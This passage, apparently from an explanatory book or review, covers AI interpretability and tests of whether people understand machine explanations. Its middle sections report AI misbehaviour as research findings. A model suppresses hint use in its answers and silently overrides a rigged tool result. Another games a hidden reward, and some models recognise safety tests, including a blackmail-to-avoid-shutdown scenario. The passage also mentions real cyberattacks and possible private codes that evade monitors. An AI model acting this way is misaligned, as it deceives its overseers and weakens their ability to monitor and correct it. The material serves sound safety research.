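A simple keyword search also found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did, and Anna would normally see only the answer. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. But some of the gap may arise because final answers are usually short and the search also counts reasoning that mentions a hint only to dismiss it.

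Researchers have also compared the reasoning a model generates with its internal activity. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes one such experiment, on what the experimenters called "reasoning theater". It reports that the models' internal activity showed they had settled on an answer early, but they went on generating reasoning.

### When the text is still useful

An explanation that omits a cause can still help people predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this with two models. The first answers a question, such as one about a patient's risk of heart disease, and the second is given that answer and predicts how the first will answer about a similar patient. The predictions improved for every model tested when the predictor was also given the first model's explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026)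 gives human users a similar task with reworded or altered questions.

As with Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation, better predictions don't prove that the explanations are faithful. This is especially true when the similar cases come from real data, as they do in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. If applicants from Anna's postcode tend to have high debts, the explanation "high debt" will help predict who else the model refuses, even if the model bases its decisions only on postcode.

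Others argue that hint tests are too easy to provide much evidence about serious misbehaviour. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps before producing the next token. Following a hint takes very few steps, but planning a long cyberattack takes many, and a model that can't do them all internally has to write down some intermediate results, which a monitor can read. Bowen Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, argued that reasoning text can be highly informative for monitoring despite being unfaithful.

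This argument seems right, but it depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that is increasing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

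A system can also compute its answer directly from its written steps. In a method called Faithful CoT, a language model translates the question into a program, and an ordinary computer runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the computer reached the answer, though not of why the model wrote that program. Young notes that this method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can turn into code.

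### Features and circuits

Researchers can read a model's internal activity instead of trusting the text it writes. For each token, a layer of the network produces an activation, which is a list of thousands of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the network computes with these numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals.

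Researchers first hoped to find one neuron per concept. But many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and by 2023 the favoured explanation was that concepts correspond to combinations of neurons. In an example from *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 "chair". Neuron 1's activity is then confusing only to someone who studies it alone. Combinations can also represent more concepts than single neurons can, since 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs.

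A feature is a pattern of activity that represents one concept. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* gives "friendship", "screwdrivers" and "Paris" as examples. With TCAV, a researcher has to choose the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder finds features without such a list. It is a small additional network that approximates each activation h by a sum

ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is the pattern for one feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active (zero or more), and b is a constant. In a common version, training adjusts the patterns and strengths to minimise

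‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The training loss is the error of the approximation plus a penalty on active features, which is λ times the sum of their strengths. Suppose λ is 0.01. An autoencoder could reproduce an activation perfectly with 40 features at a strength of 0.2 each, for a loss of 0.01 × 8 = 0.08. If it can get within an error of 0.03 using three features whose strengths add up to 2, the loss is only 0.03 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.05, so training favours the three. People or other language models then name each feature after looking at the texts that activate it most.

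In 2023 Anthropic's researchers used this method to extract thousands of features from a toy language model with 512 neurons, including one that seemed to stand for God. Later work was disappointing, as different teams got different features from the same model, and closer inspection showed that a "God" feature might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. The usual overall scores for autoencoders didn't help much, because they often can't distinguish features the network has learned from ones that would appear in a network with random weights. Adebayo's test had revealed the same problem in some saliency maps.

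Features represent concepts. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* describes a circuit as a set of features that work together as an algorithm. To trace a circuit, researchers pick an output and calculate its gradient with respect to each feature, as a saliency map does for each pixel. They multiply each gradient by the feature's activity to get its contribution, so a feature with an activity of 3 and a gradient of 0.5 contributes 1.5. They then repeat the calculation for the earlier features that activated each feature, working back to the input. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph. Since gradients describe only small changes, researchers also suppress a feature and check whether the output changes.

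### Translating activity into words

An attribution graph takes an expert a long time to read, whereas several newer tools produce words directly. One of these, the Jacobian lens, uses a fixed formula for each layer. Researchers derive the formula by measuring how activity at that layer affects what comes later, then averaging over many positions in text. Noisy positions can spoil the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into groups and mostly discard the groups that give poor readings.

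An activation oracle is a copy of the model with extra training to take activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Activation Oracles* that such oracles match or beat the best earlier methods on auditing tests. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

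Oracles also need training examples for which somebody knows the right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with a round trip. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. A second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

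‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the smaller this error is, so it learns to write texts that preserve what was in the activation. After training, the reconstructions account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation between activations.

The formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The team looked for one by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

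The texts do contain false statements, though, at a rate that stayed about the same throughout training. One explanation of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't include. These errors may arise partly because the team first trained the verbalizer on summaries of the text the model was reading, which teaches it to guess at context. Statements are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, and when they recur over several tokens.

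### The sum that came to 491

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its automated tests showed that the model sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, a user asked Claude to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

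Several explanations fit Claude's outward behavior. It might have noticed the tool's error and silently corrected it, or it might hardly have used the tool's result. If asked, Claude would give a fluent explanation, but that explanation might not be reliable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first ran the verbalizer on the activations at successive tokens. The texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 before the tool returned anything, and later used this stored answer. The texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude gave the answer.

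Next they checked this account with an attribution graph, which doesn't involve the verbalizer. Features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem. An "ends in 92" feature was active on the tool's output. Both fed into the final answer, and the stored 91 had the stronger influence.

Both methods therefore indicate that Claude had its own answer and that this answer prevailed, but they don't show why Claude didn't mention the conflict. The texts for earlier tokens contain no references to deception, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the later references as a sign that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it planned to deceive. That is a reasonable guess, but the verbalizer leaves out a fifth or more of the variation, so it could have missed an earlier sign.

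### Checking a translation against behaviour

If a text describes what drives the model, editing the text should let researchers change the model's behaviour predictably. The team tried this on a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 ended the next line with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text at the line break already mentioned rabbits. In that text, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's activation at the line break. The most common endings became "mouse" and "house".

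The edit worked only about half the time, and it could have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely everywhere. A second experiment addressed that objection. Claude's instructions contained a scoring formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became more frequent, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. The edit contained no numbers, so it can't have worked by promoting a particular answer.

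Claims about how a model understands its situation are harder to check. In one safety test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It did not, and it wrote nothing about a test, but the verbalizer produced "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If that is accurate, the good behaviour may be weak evidence of what Claude would do outside a test.

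The researchers couldn't observe the suspicion directly, so they checked whether signs of it rose and fell as expected. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, the signs appeared in 16 per cent of runs in a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations with users. Rewriting the test scenarios to be more realistic also reduced the signs.

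This is good evidence that the texts track something about tests. But the team counted a run if any one of 50 sampled tokens showed signs of recognising a test, and in some texts the only sign was a remark that the task fitted the SWE-bench format. A model can recognise a benchmark without behaving better because it is being watched. To show that recognition improves behaviour, researchers would have to remove the recognition and see whether the behaviour gets worse.

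Anthropic also tested whether the tool helps find a hidden fault. Its researchers had trained a small Claude model to have a secret motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor with the tool failed in most attempts, but it identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of them without seeing the data used to instil it. With other tools it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time.

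### From complete explanation to useful tools

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track and had "a real chance of success". Others were already lowering their aims. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In an interview recorded that July, Wiblin described Nanda's newer hope as detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time and combining this with other safeguards.

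Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, made this the policy of their whole team. They now recommend choosing a task with a measurable result first and then using whatever method does it best. They had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders by the standard measures of approximation error and sparsity, but in hindsight they couldn't say what a somewhat lower error was good for. They learned more when they tested the autoencoders on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be largely false.

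Their model case came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not misbehaved in any of the company's existing alignment tests, mainly because it recognised them as tests. Lindsey's team did not need a full account of the network to find the pattern of activity that accompanied this recognition and subtract it. When they did so, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into readable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, both because written reasoning may become less informative and because Claude and other systems have actually misbehaved, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to find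 out what led to it.

A complete account of a model's internal activity had also proved difficult. Translating that activity into text was working well enough for Anthropic to base some of its production monitors on it, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

### The case for full mechanisms

For safety, the main weakness of partial tools is that they can't reliably rule out deception. A tool that detects some signs of deception in a model's activity is useful even if it misses many others. But a failure to find any is reassuring only if the tool would have caught them, and researchers need a fairly complete picture of the network to know that.

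Critics also doubt that aiming at practical results will ever produce such a picture. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to predict what practical results their work would produce within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace a statement in a text translation to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the verbalizer's output may describe thinking that never happened. Attribution graphs can resolve some of these problems in individual cases, as they did for the sum, but only if researchers keep working on mechanisms.

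In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that full understanding is closer than most of the field believes. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata thinks researchers misread the evidence that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cats and cars, but when he looked again, he decided that it detects a V shape. In a language model, a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" also responded to seemingly random characters in web addresses, which contained "pr" words once decoded.

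Cammarata's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, is that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. If this is right, researchers can study the neurons directly, without an autoencoder that may add artefacts. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) describes what complete success might allow, such as monitoring a deployed model for deception in real time or turning down the parts responsible for cheating.

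Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but the excitement overdone, and warns against comparing the 90 per cent directly with earlier estimates as low as 1.7 per cent. Naming neurons is also far from explaining behaviour. If 3 per cent of poles are unexplained and scattered at random, a behaviour that depends on 20 poles has a 46 per cent chance of involving at least one unexplained pole. Cammarata expects the gaps to shrink as more neurons are explained, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it.

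## How can comprehension be measured?

Researchers can check an explanation against a model by deleting pixels or randomising weights, but these checks don't measure whether people understand the explanation. Measuring that requires a test with people, and researchers first have to decide what those people should be able to do after reading it.

### Michie's three criteria

Donald Michie suggested an answer in 1988 with three criteria for machine learning, each harder to meet than the last. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbols, such as written rules. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach those rules to a person, who then does the task better than they would after studying the data alone.

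If the bank's neural network predicts repayment better after training on 10,000 loans than on 1,000, it meets the weak criterion. A program that improves in the same way and also expresses what it has learned as a six-question tree meets the strong one. To test the ultra-strong criterion, the bank would need one group of trainee loan officers to study the tree and another to study the old loan files, and then have both judge new applications. If both groups get 80 per cent right, the tree is readable but no better than the files for teaching trainees.

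Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that they knew of no documented attempt in thirty years to show that a system met the ultra-strong criterion. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody had defined human understanding of symbolic rules in a way that experimenters could use. Their co-author Tarek Besold also helped to organise the Bari workshop.

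### A reading test for programs

The team took its definition from the comprehension tests that schools use. A child reads a short passage and answers questions about it. Some answers are in the text and others require a small inference. The share of correct answers measures how well the child understood the passage.

Muggleton and colleagues replaced the passage with a logic program. They define a program's comprehensibility, for a given population, as the average accuracy with which people use it to classify new cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The cases are chosen at random from the program's subject area. Comprehensibility is therefore always relative to a population, such as computer science students or loan officers.

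A small program about families shows what such a test involves:

p(X, Y) if r(X, Z) and r(Z, Y)

r(X, Y) if father(X, Y)

r(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)

The capital letters stand for any person. By the first rule, p holds between X and Y if r holds from X to some third person Z and from Z to Y. By the other two rules, r holds between a father or mother and their child. Given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, the reader has to decide whether p holds between John and Harry.

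A reader can work this out mechanically. John is Mary's father, so r holds between John and Mary. Mary is Harry's mother, so r holds between Mary and Harry. With Mary as Z, both conditions of the first rule hold, so the answer is yes. But a reader who notices that r means "parent" and p means "grandparent" can answer from the family tree without applying the rules.

### Recognising a grandparent

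The first experiment tested whether that kind of recognition matters. In April 2016, 87 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück took the test in class. All had completed at least one course in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. Muggleton and colleagues excluded three who didn't finish and six who chose "don't know" for more than half of the questions, leaving 78.

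Every student worked through programs for four family relations, each called p, and answered seven questions on each. Five were about whether p held between two people, and two were about which people satisfied p. The students also had to suggest a meaningful name for p, either before or after answering the questions. Some saw the words "father" and "mother" in the rules, and others saw meaningless codes instead. For two of the four relations, each student's program included a helper rule like r.

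The table gives the average scores out of seven. The team defines a program's size as the number of relation names and variables in it. The overall averages combine the published group averages.

| Relation | Size without helper rule | Size with helper rule | Students who named it correctly | Their score | Score of those who named it wrongly | Average of all 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
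| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

Students who named a relation correctly scored higher on all four, by between one and nearly three questions. Recognising the concept may have helped them to answer, or stronger students may simply be better at both tasks. Notes that some students made in a pilot study at Imperial College London support the first explanation, because these students had named the relations before answering without being told to. However, scores did not generally rise when the researchers told students to think of a name before answering, so the experiment doesn't show that finding a name improves understanding.

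A simple error in the program may explain why only 28 students recognised "grandfather" when 50 recognised the broader "grandparent". As printed, the grandfather program with the helper rule defines a parent of somebody's father, which includes grandmothers and leaves out a mother's father. If students saw that version, "grandfather" was the wrong name for it.

Students scored higher on all four relations when the rules used familiar words, though the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather. As the team had expected, helper rules did not make programs easier to understand in general. They seemed to help only with great-grandparent, where one helper rule replaces a list of eight near-identical rules, and only for students who saw meaningless codes and named the relation last. Even that result was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

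### Learning chemistry from a machine

Everyone knows what a grandparent is, so the first experiment couldn't show that a machine had taught anyone a new concept. For the second, in December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent program as chemistry. Students had to imagine working in a laboratory with substances called names such as aa, ab and ac, where two reactions turn one substance into another. They saw a list of known reactions and test results for ten pairs of substances, five of which were "exothermic" (releasing heat).

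A pair was exothermic if exactly two reactions led from the first substance to the second. For example, one reaction turns ac into ag and another turns ag into an, so the pair ac and an is exothermic. Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, expressed this in four rules, one for each combination of the two reactions. Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that searches for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

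Of the 43 students, 22 first had to find the rules themselves from the test results. Thirteen wrote something down, and only one got it right. The researchers left that student out of the score analysis, and the other 21 in the group answered an average of 1.76 out of seven questions correctly. They then saw Metagol's rules, took a second test of the same kind and averaged 5.24. The remaining 21 students did an unrelated task before seeing the rules and averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24.

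Muggleton and colleagues described this as the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. The design supports that claim fairly well. The second group had no practice with the questions, so its lead over the unaided students can't be due to taking the test twice. Including the excluded student, with full marks on both tests, would raise the first group's averages only to about 2.0 and 5.3.

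The unaided score of 1.76 is strangely low. Guessing every answer would score about 3 on average, because five questions had two possible answers and the other two had four. Many students probably chose "don't know", which scored nothing, so part of the rise from 1.76 may come from students becoming willing to answer. Students who saw the rules without practice scored about 1.3 questions above the guessing average.

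The result also has a limited scope. The students could read Prolog, whereas most loan applicants and doctors can't. The chemistry was invented, with 17 substances and no errors in the data, and Metagol's rules were correct. Students took the test immediately, so the study didn't measure what they would have remembered a week later.

A deeper problem is that the test asks people to apply rules they have just read. A student can get full marks by matching letters to rules, one step at a time, without noticing that "exothermic" means "two steps apart". In the first experiment, the page with the first question even showed the program again, although the definition requires people to work without seeing it again. A high score shows that people can use the rules, but not that they could explain them to a colleague or tell when an exception is justified, as Clancey's medical students needed to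 do with tetracycline.

### When an explanation makes people worse

If accuracy on new cases measures comprehension, the benefit of an explanation is a subtraction. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the explanatory effect as

E = C(explained) − C(unaided)

where C(explained) is the average accuracy of people who studied an explanation of what the machine learned, and C(unaided) that of people who studied only the examples. In the chemistry experiment, students who went straight to the rules got 62 per cent of the questions right and unaided students 25 per cent, so E was 37 percentage points. If E is below zero, the explanation did harm.

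Harm is possible because a person can learn half of a rule and then misapply it. Michie suggested that people understand only programs in a "human window", with the right balance between how much they have to store and how much they have to compute. Ai and colleagues turned this into a "cognitive window" with two bounds.

The first bound is on learning the rules. They assume that people learn by searching through possible sets of rules, and that there is a limit to how many they can search. The number of possible sets is

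mⁿ × p⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ

where n is the number of rules in the set, m is the number of patterns a rule can follow, p is the number of basic relations available, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In their experiments m was 4, and both p and j were 2, so each additional rule multiplied the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. There are 1,024 possible sets of two rules, about a million sets of four, and about 34 billion sets of seven. Beyond a limit that depends on the group of people, the theory predicts that an explanation does harm.

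The second bound is on applying the rules. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols a person handles while carrying out a rule, and compare the total with that for solving the problem from basic knowledge alone. Looking up one move in noughts and crosses adds up to 34 units: 12 for the question, including ten for the board, 21 for the answer, which contains the boards before and after the move, and one for confirming it. The theory predicts no benefit if the total for following the explanation is at least as high as the total for working without it.

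### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues first looked for these effects in noughts and crosses itself. They found no consistent effect in trials with undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and people recruited online. They suspected that the adults already played too well to improve much and that the explanations overwhelmed the pupils.

So they disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game. Players take turns to occupy nine territories spread over three islands, and each territory is marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. These winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

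A machine-learning program produced rules for winning a game in one, two or three moves. A player wins in one by making a winning move. A player can win in two by making a move that leaves them with two "pairs" and the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty, and the opponent can block only one pair at a time. A player can win in three by making a move that gives them exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and that leads to a position they can win in two.

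The window predicts a different effect for each. Nobody needs to be taught to make a winning move, so the first should have no effect. The second should help, because counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. The third contains seven rules when written out in full, which may be too many to learn.

Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine, and then faced the 15 again, rotated or flipped. Everyone found out the right answers during training, but only the machine-aided group also saw text and pictures explaining the right and wrong moves. Ninety people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the researchers analysed the results of 58 whose starting scores were close to average, 29 in each group.

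After training, the machine-aided group did better than the self-taught group on positions winnable in two moves (p = 0.028), but no better on positions winnable in one. On positions winnable in three, the two groups had started at the same level, but the machine-aided group's performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues also report that this performance was significantly worse than that of people learning unaided, as their definition of harm requires.

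They repeated the trial with students at the University of Bamberg, but several dropped out. After they selected students by starting score as before, two remained in the self-taught group and seven in the machine-aided group. The comparison found no significant effect, but a group of two is too small to support a conclusion.

The three-move result is good evidence that an explanation can make people worse at a task, but weaker evidence for the first bound of the window. Ai and colleagues estimated how many rules people could take in from how much of the three-move strategy participants could describe afterwards. This was about two rules for the online group and four for the students. They then used the same participants to confirm that seven rules were too many. An independent test would estimate the limit in one experiment and use it to predict harm in another.

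*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) describes a later trial about sorting. Participants used a balance to put fruits in order of weight, and learned to merge two sorted rows either before or after learning to sort a jumbled one. Half of each group saw explanations of merging that were based on rules from a version of Metagol.

A sorting answer can be nearly right, so the researchers scored each one by its rank correlation with the correct order. Someone who puts six fruits in the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 has misplaced only one and scores 0.66, but would score 0 if the answer were marked simply right or wrong. Among the 79 people analysed, those who learned merging first were significantly better at sorting. The explanations had no significant effect on the scores for either task. The second bound had predicted this for merging, because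 following the machine's rules took as much effort as working from basic knowledge.

### Explanations written by language models

In these trials, researchers had to turn the machine's rules into readable text using handmade templates for each subject. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate that work. An inductive logic program learned rules, two language models specialised in code described what the rules did, and a third model combined the descriptions into an explanation for people without technical training. Three language models then scored the explanations for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and depth.

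The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, because either result then rules out half of them. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would yield. With eight possible faults, a test that separates four from four yields one bit, the maximum, while a test that separates one from seven yields 0.54 bits. They adjusted the scores so that the best available test in each circuit scored 1.

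After three lessons on circuits, participants chose tests for 15 problems. Five were about circuits, five about blocked water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all of them, so the trial also tested whether people could transfer what they had learned. The researchers recruited 150 people and excluded six who took very long on the problems. Of the remaining 144 people, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by human experts.

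The team's preregistered analysis found no significant effect of these conditions in any of the three subjects (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). It therefore did not show that either kind of explanation taught people more than self-study did. It could have missed a small benefit, since a simple comparison of groups of 40 and 62 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.57 standard deviations or larger.

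The AI judges had scored the automated explanations above those from a single model working without the code specialists, and above the hand-made templates from the game and sorting trials. But they also gave high scores to some explanations of the second lesson that ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error. Human experts found and rejected these while reviewing the top quarter of the explanations to choose the ones for the trial, so the participants got better material than selection by score alone would have given them.

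Expert-written explanations may have helped some people. The researchers divided participants by how well they did on their first problem. Among the 56 who did well, those with expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those with automated explanations or none. The team found this exploratory result by examining subgroups after the main analysis. For lists, the advantage appeared only among strong starters who also read for longer, and for pipes only among strong starters who read quickly, on the harder problems. Trying several such divisions is likely to produce some differences by chance, so a new trial would have to test the effect in a group chosen in advance.

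Ai and colleagues think length explains the contrast. The experts' explanations were brief and focused on the decision rule, while the automated ones were well organised but wordy. The judges' instructions didn't penalise wordiness enough to matter. This fits the cognitive window, but the trial didn't vary length separately. The language models also date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones might do better. Researchers would need another trial with people to find out, because high marks from AI judges didn't predict learning in this one.

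### Real tasks, simple tasks and no people at all

Accuracy after brief study is only one possible measure. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use.

At the application-grounded level, experts do their actual work with the system. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives the example of a diagnostic aid, which researchers should test by having doctors make diagnoses with it and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. The bank would watch its loan officers handle real applications. This evidence is the most relevant but also the most expensive to collect, and a result for one bank's officers may not hold elsewhere. The test also measures decisions rather than understanding, since an officer can decide well by copying an accurate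 model's verdict without understanding it. Whether explanations improve decisions is a separate question.

Human-grounded evaluation uses people but simplifies the task. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that researchers choose it largely because the intended users are hard to recruit. The family programs, the invented chemistry and the Island Game are all examples. Such experiments let researchers control what each person sees, but they don't show that a busy loan officer would react like a student in a classroom.

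Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a formal property that they assume goes with comprehensibility, such as the number of rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most suitable for kinds of model already validated in experiments with people. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) points out that the difficulty is choosing the property. Scores from AI judges are a recent example of the same approach, and they need checks like the circuit trial.

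### Size and time

Size is the most popular of these stand-ins because a computer can count rules quickly and minimise the count during training. But a smaller program may not be easier to understand. In the family experiment, students averaged 6.2 out of seven on the great-grandparent program, which had up to 96 symbols, but 4.2 on the ancestor program, which never had more than 30.

The ancestor program is short because it refers to itself. X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of Y. To apply the second part, a reader has to start again with a new person and remember where she was. The eight rules for great-grandparent are long but repetitive, and each one takes three simple steps. Counting symbols doesn't capture this difference. The comparison isn't perfect, because the students may have been tired by the time they reached ancestor,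 which always came last, and practice may have helped them with great-grandparent, which came straight after grandparent.

The layout of rules affects how well people understand them, as does their length. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and others that compared rule lists with sets of independent rules. People answered questions about the independent rules faster and more accurately. When asked to describe in writing which cases belonged to a class, they were three times as accurate with the independent rules and wrote shorter descriptions.

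Reading time is another convenient measure, since a confusing program should slow people down. In the family experiment, students who took longer tended to score lower, but the correlation was −0.38, so time accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. In Narayanan's experiment with alien diets, longer rules slowed people down but hardly changed their accuracy. Reading time is also ambiguous, because a slow reader may be confused or just careful, and a fast one may have given up.

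### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can also show people a new input and ask what the model will output. This is close to the reading test, since using a program to classify a case means working out the program's answer. In the chemistry experiment, Metagol's rules were correct, so a correct prediction of the program's output was also a correct answer about the chemistry.

When a model is imperfect, scoring people against its outputs gives different results from scoring them against what actually happened. Suppose the bank's rules are right about 80 per cent of applicants. A trainee who applies them without error understands the model completely but judges only 80 per cent of applicants correctly. If a trainee who studied the files gets 85 per cent right, the rules fail Michie's ultra-strong test, even though they are perfectly comprehensible. A regulator who wants to know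 how the model treats the self-employed should therefore score people against the model's outputs, and a bank that wants better loan officers should score them against what borrowers did.

Prediction tests can be too easy. If a model refuses 85 per cent of applicants, a person who always answers "refuse" is right 85 per cent of the time. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing people on equal numbers of approvals and refusals, or by changing one fact about an applicant and asking whether the output changes. But even a perfect score shows only what Sokol and Flach call functional understanding, which isn't enough for an engineer who has to repair the model.

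The type of explanation may affect how well people understand a system. In a 2009 study by Brian Lim and colleagues, which Muggleton and colleagues summarise, people saw examples of how a system behaved and then took a test on how it worked. Those who had read why the system did something understood it better, and trusted it more, than those who had read why it did not do something else. One might expect the opposite from Miller's account of contrastive explanation.

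### Asking people what they understood

The easiest way to test comprehension in people is to ask them whether an explanation made sense. Their answers matter if the aim is to make a product people will accept, but they are poor evidence of understanding. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people overrate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to write out how a device worked.

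Ratings and performance sometimes agree. In a 2011 study that Muggleton and colleagues cite, people were faster, more accurate and more confident with decision tables than with the other formats tested, and they rated the tables easiest to use. The researchers could see this agreement only because they measured both. Ai and colleagues warn that how well people already understand a subject may bias their self-reports. For example, an experienced loan officer may find an explanation clear because she fills in its gaps herself.

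Asking people to explain the rule in their own words is more demanding. In the Island Game, participants who described a one-move win well had almost always chosen the right move, while those who described it badly usually hadn't. Nobody described three-move wins well, yet the online participants had chosen the right move in about half of the cases they had to describe, and the students in about 70 per cent. Some of those moves were probably lucky guesses. Others may reflect a skill that people can use but can't put into words, which would count as no understanding in a written test.

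## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A loan officer who understands a model perfectly may still be unable to tell which of its predictions are wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure people's decisions directly to find out whether explanations improve them.

### When to follow advice

In most of these experiments, an AI system recommends an answer, with or without an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. By a common definition, reliance is appropriate when the person accepts right recommendations and rejects wrong ones. Accepting a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Complementary performance means the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

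Suppose a loan officer judges 75 of 100 applications correctly on her own, and the bank's model judges 80 correctly. With the model's advice, she accepts 76 of its 80 correct recommendations and 10 of its 20 wrong ones. She can only approve or refuse, so she is also right on the 10 applications where she rejects a wrong recommendation. She therefore judges 86 correctly, more than she or the model did alone. This is complementary performance, although she over-relied on the model in half of the cases it got wrong.

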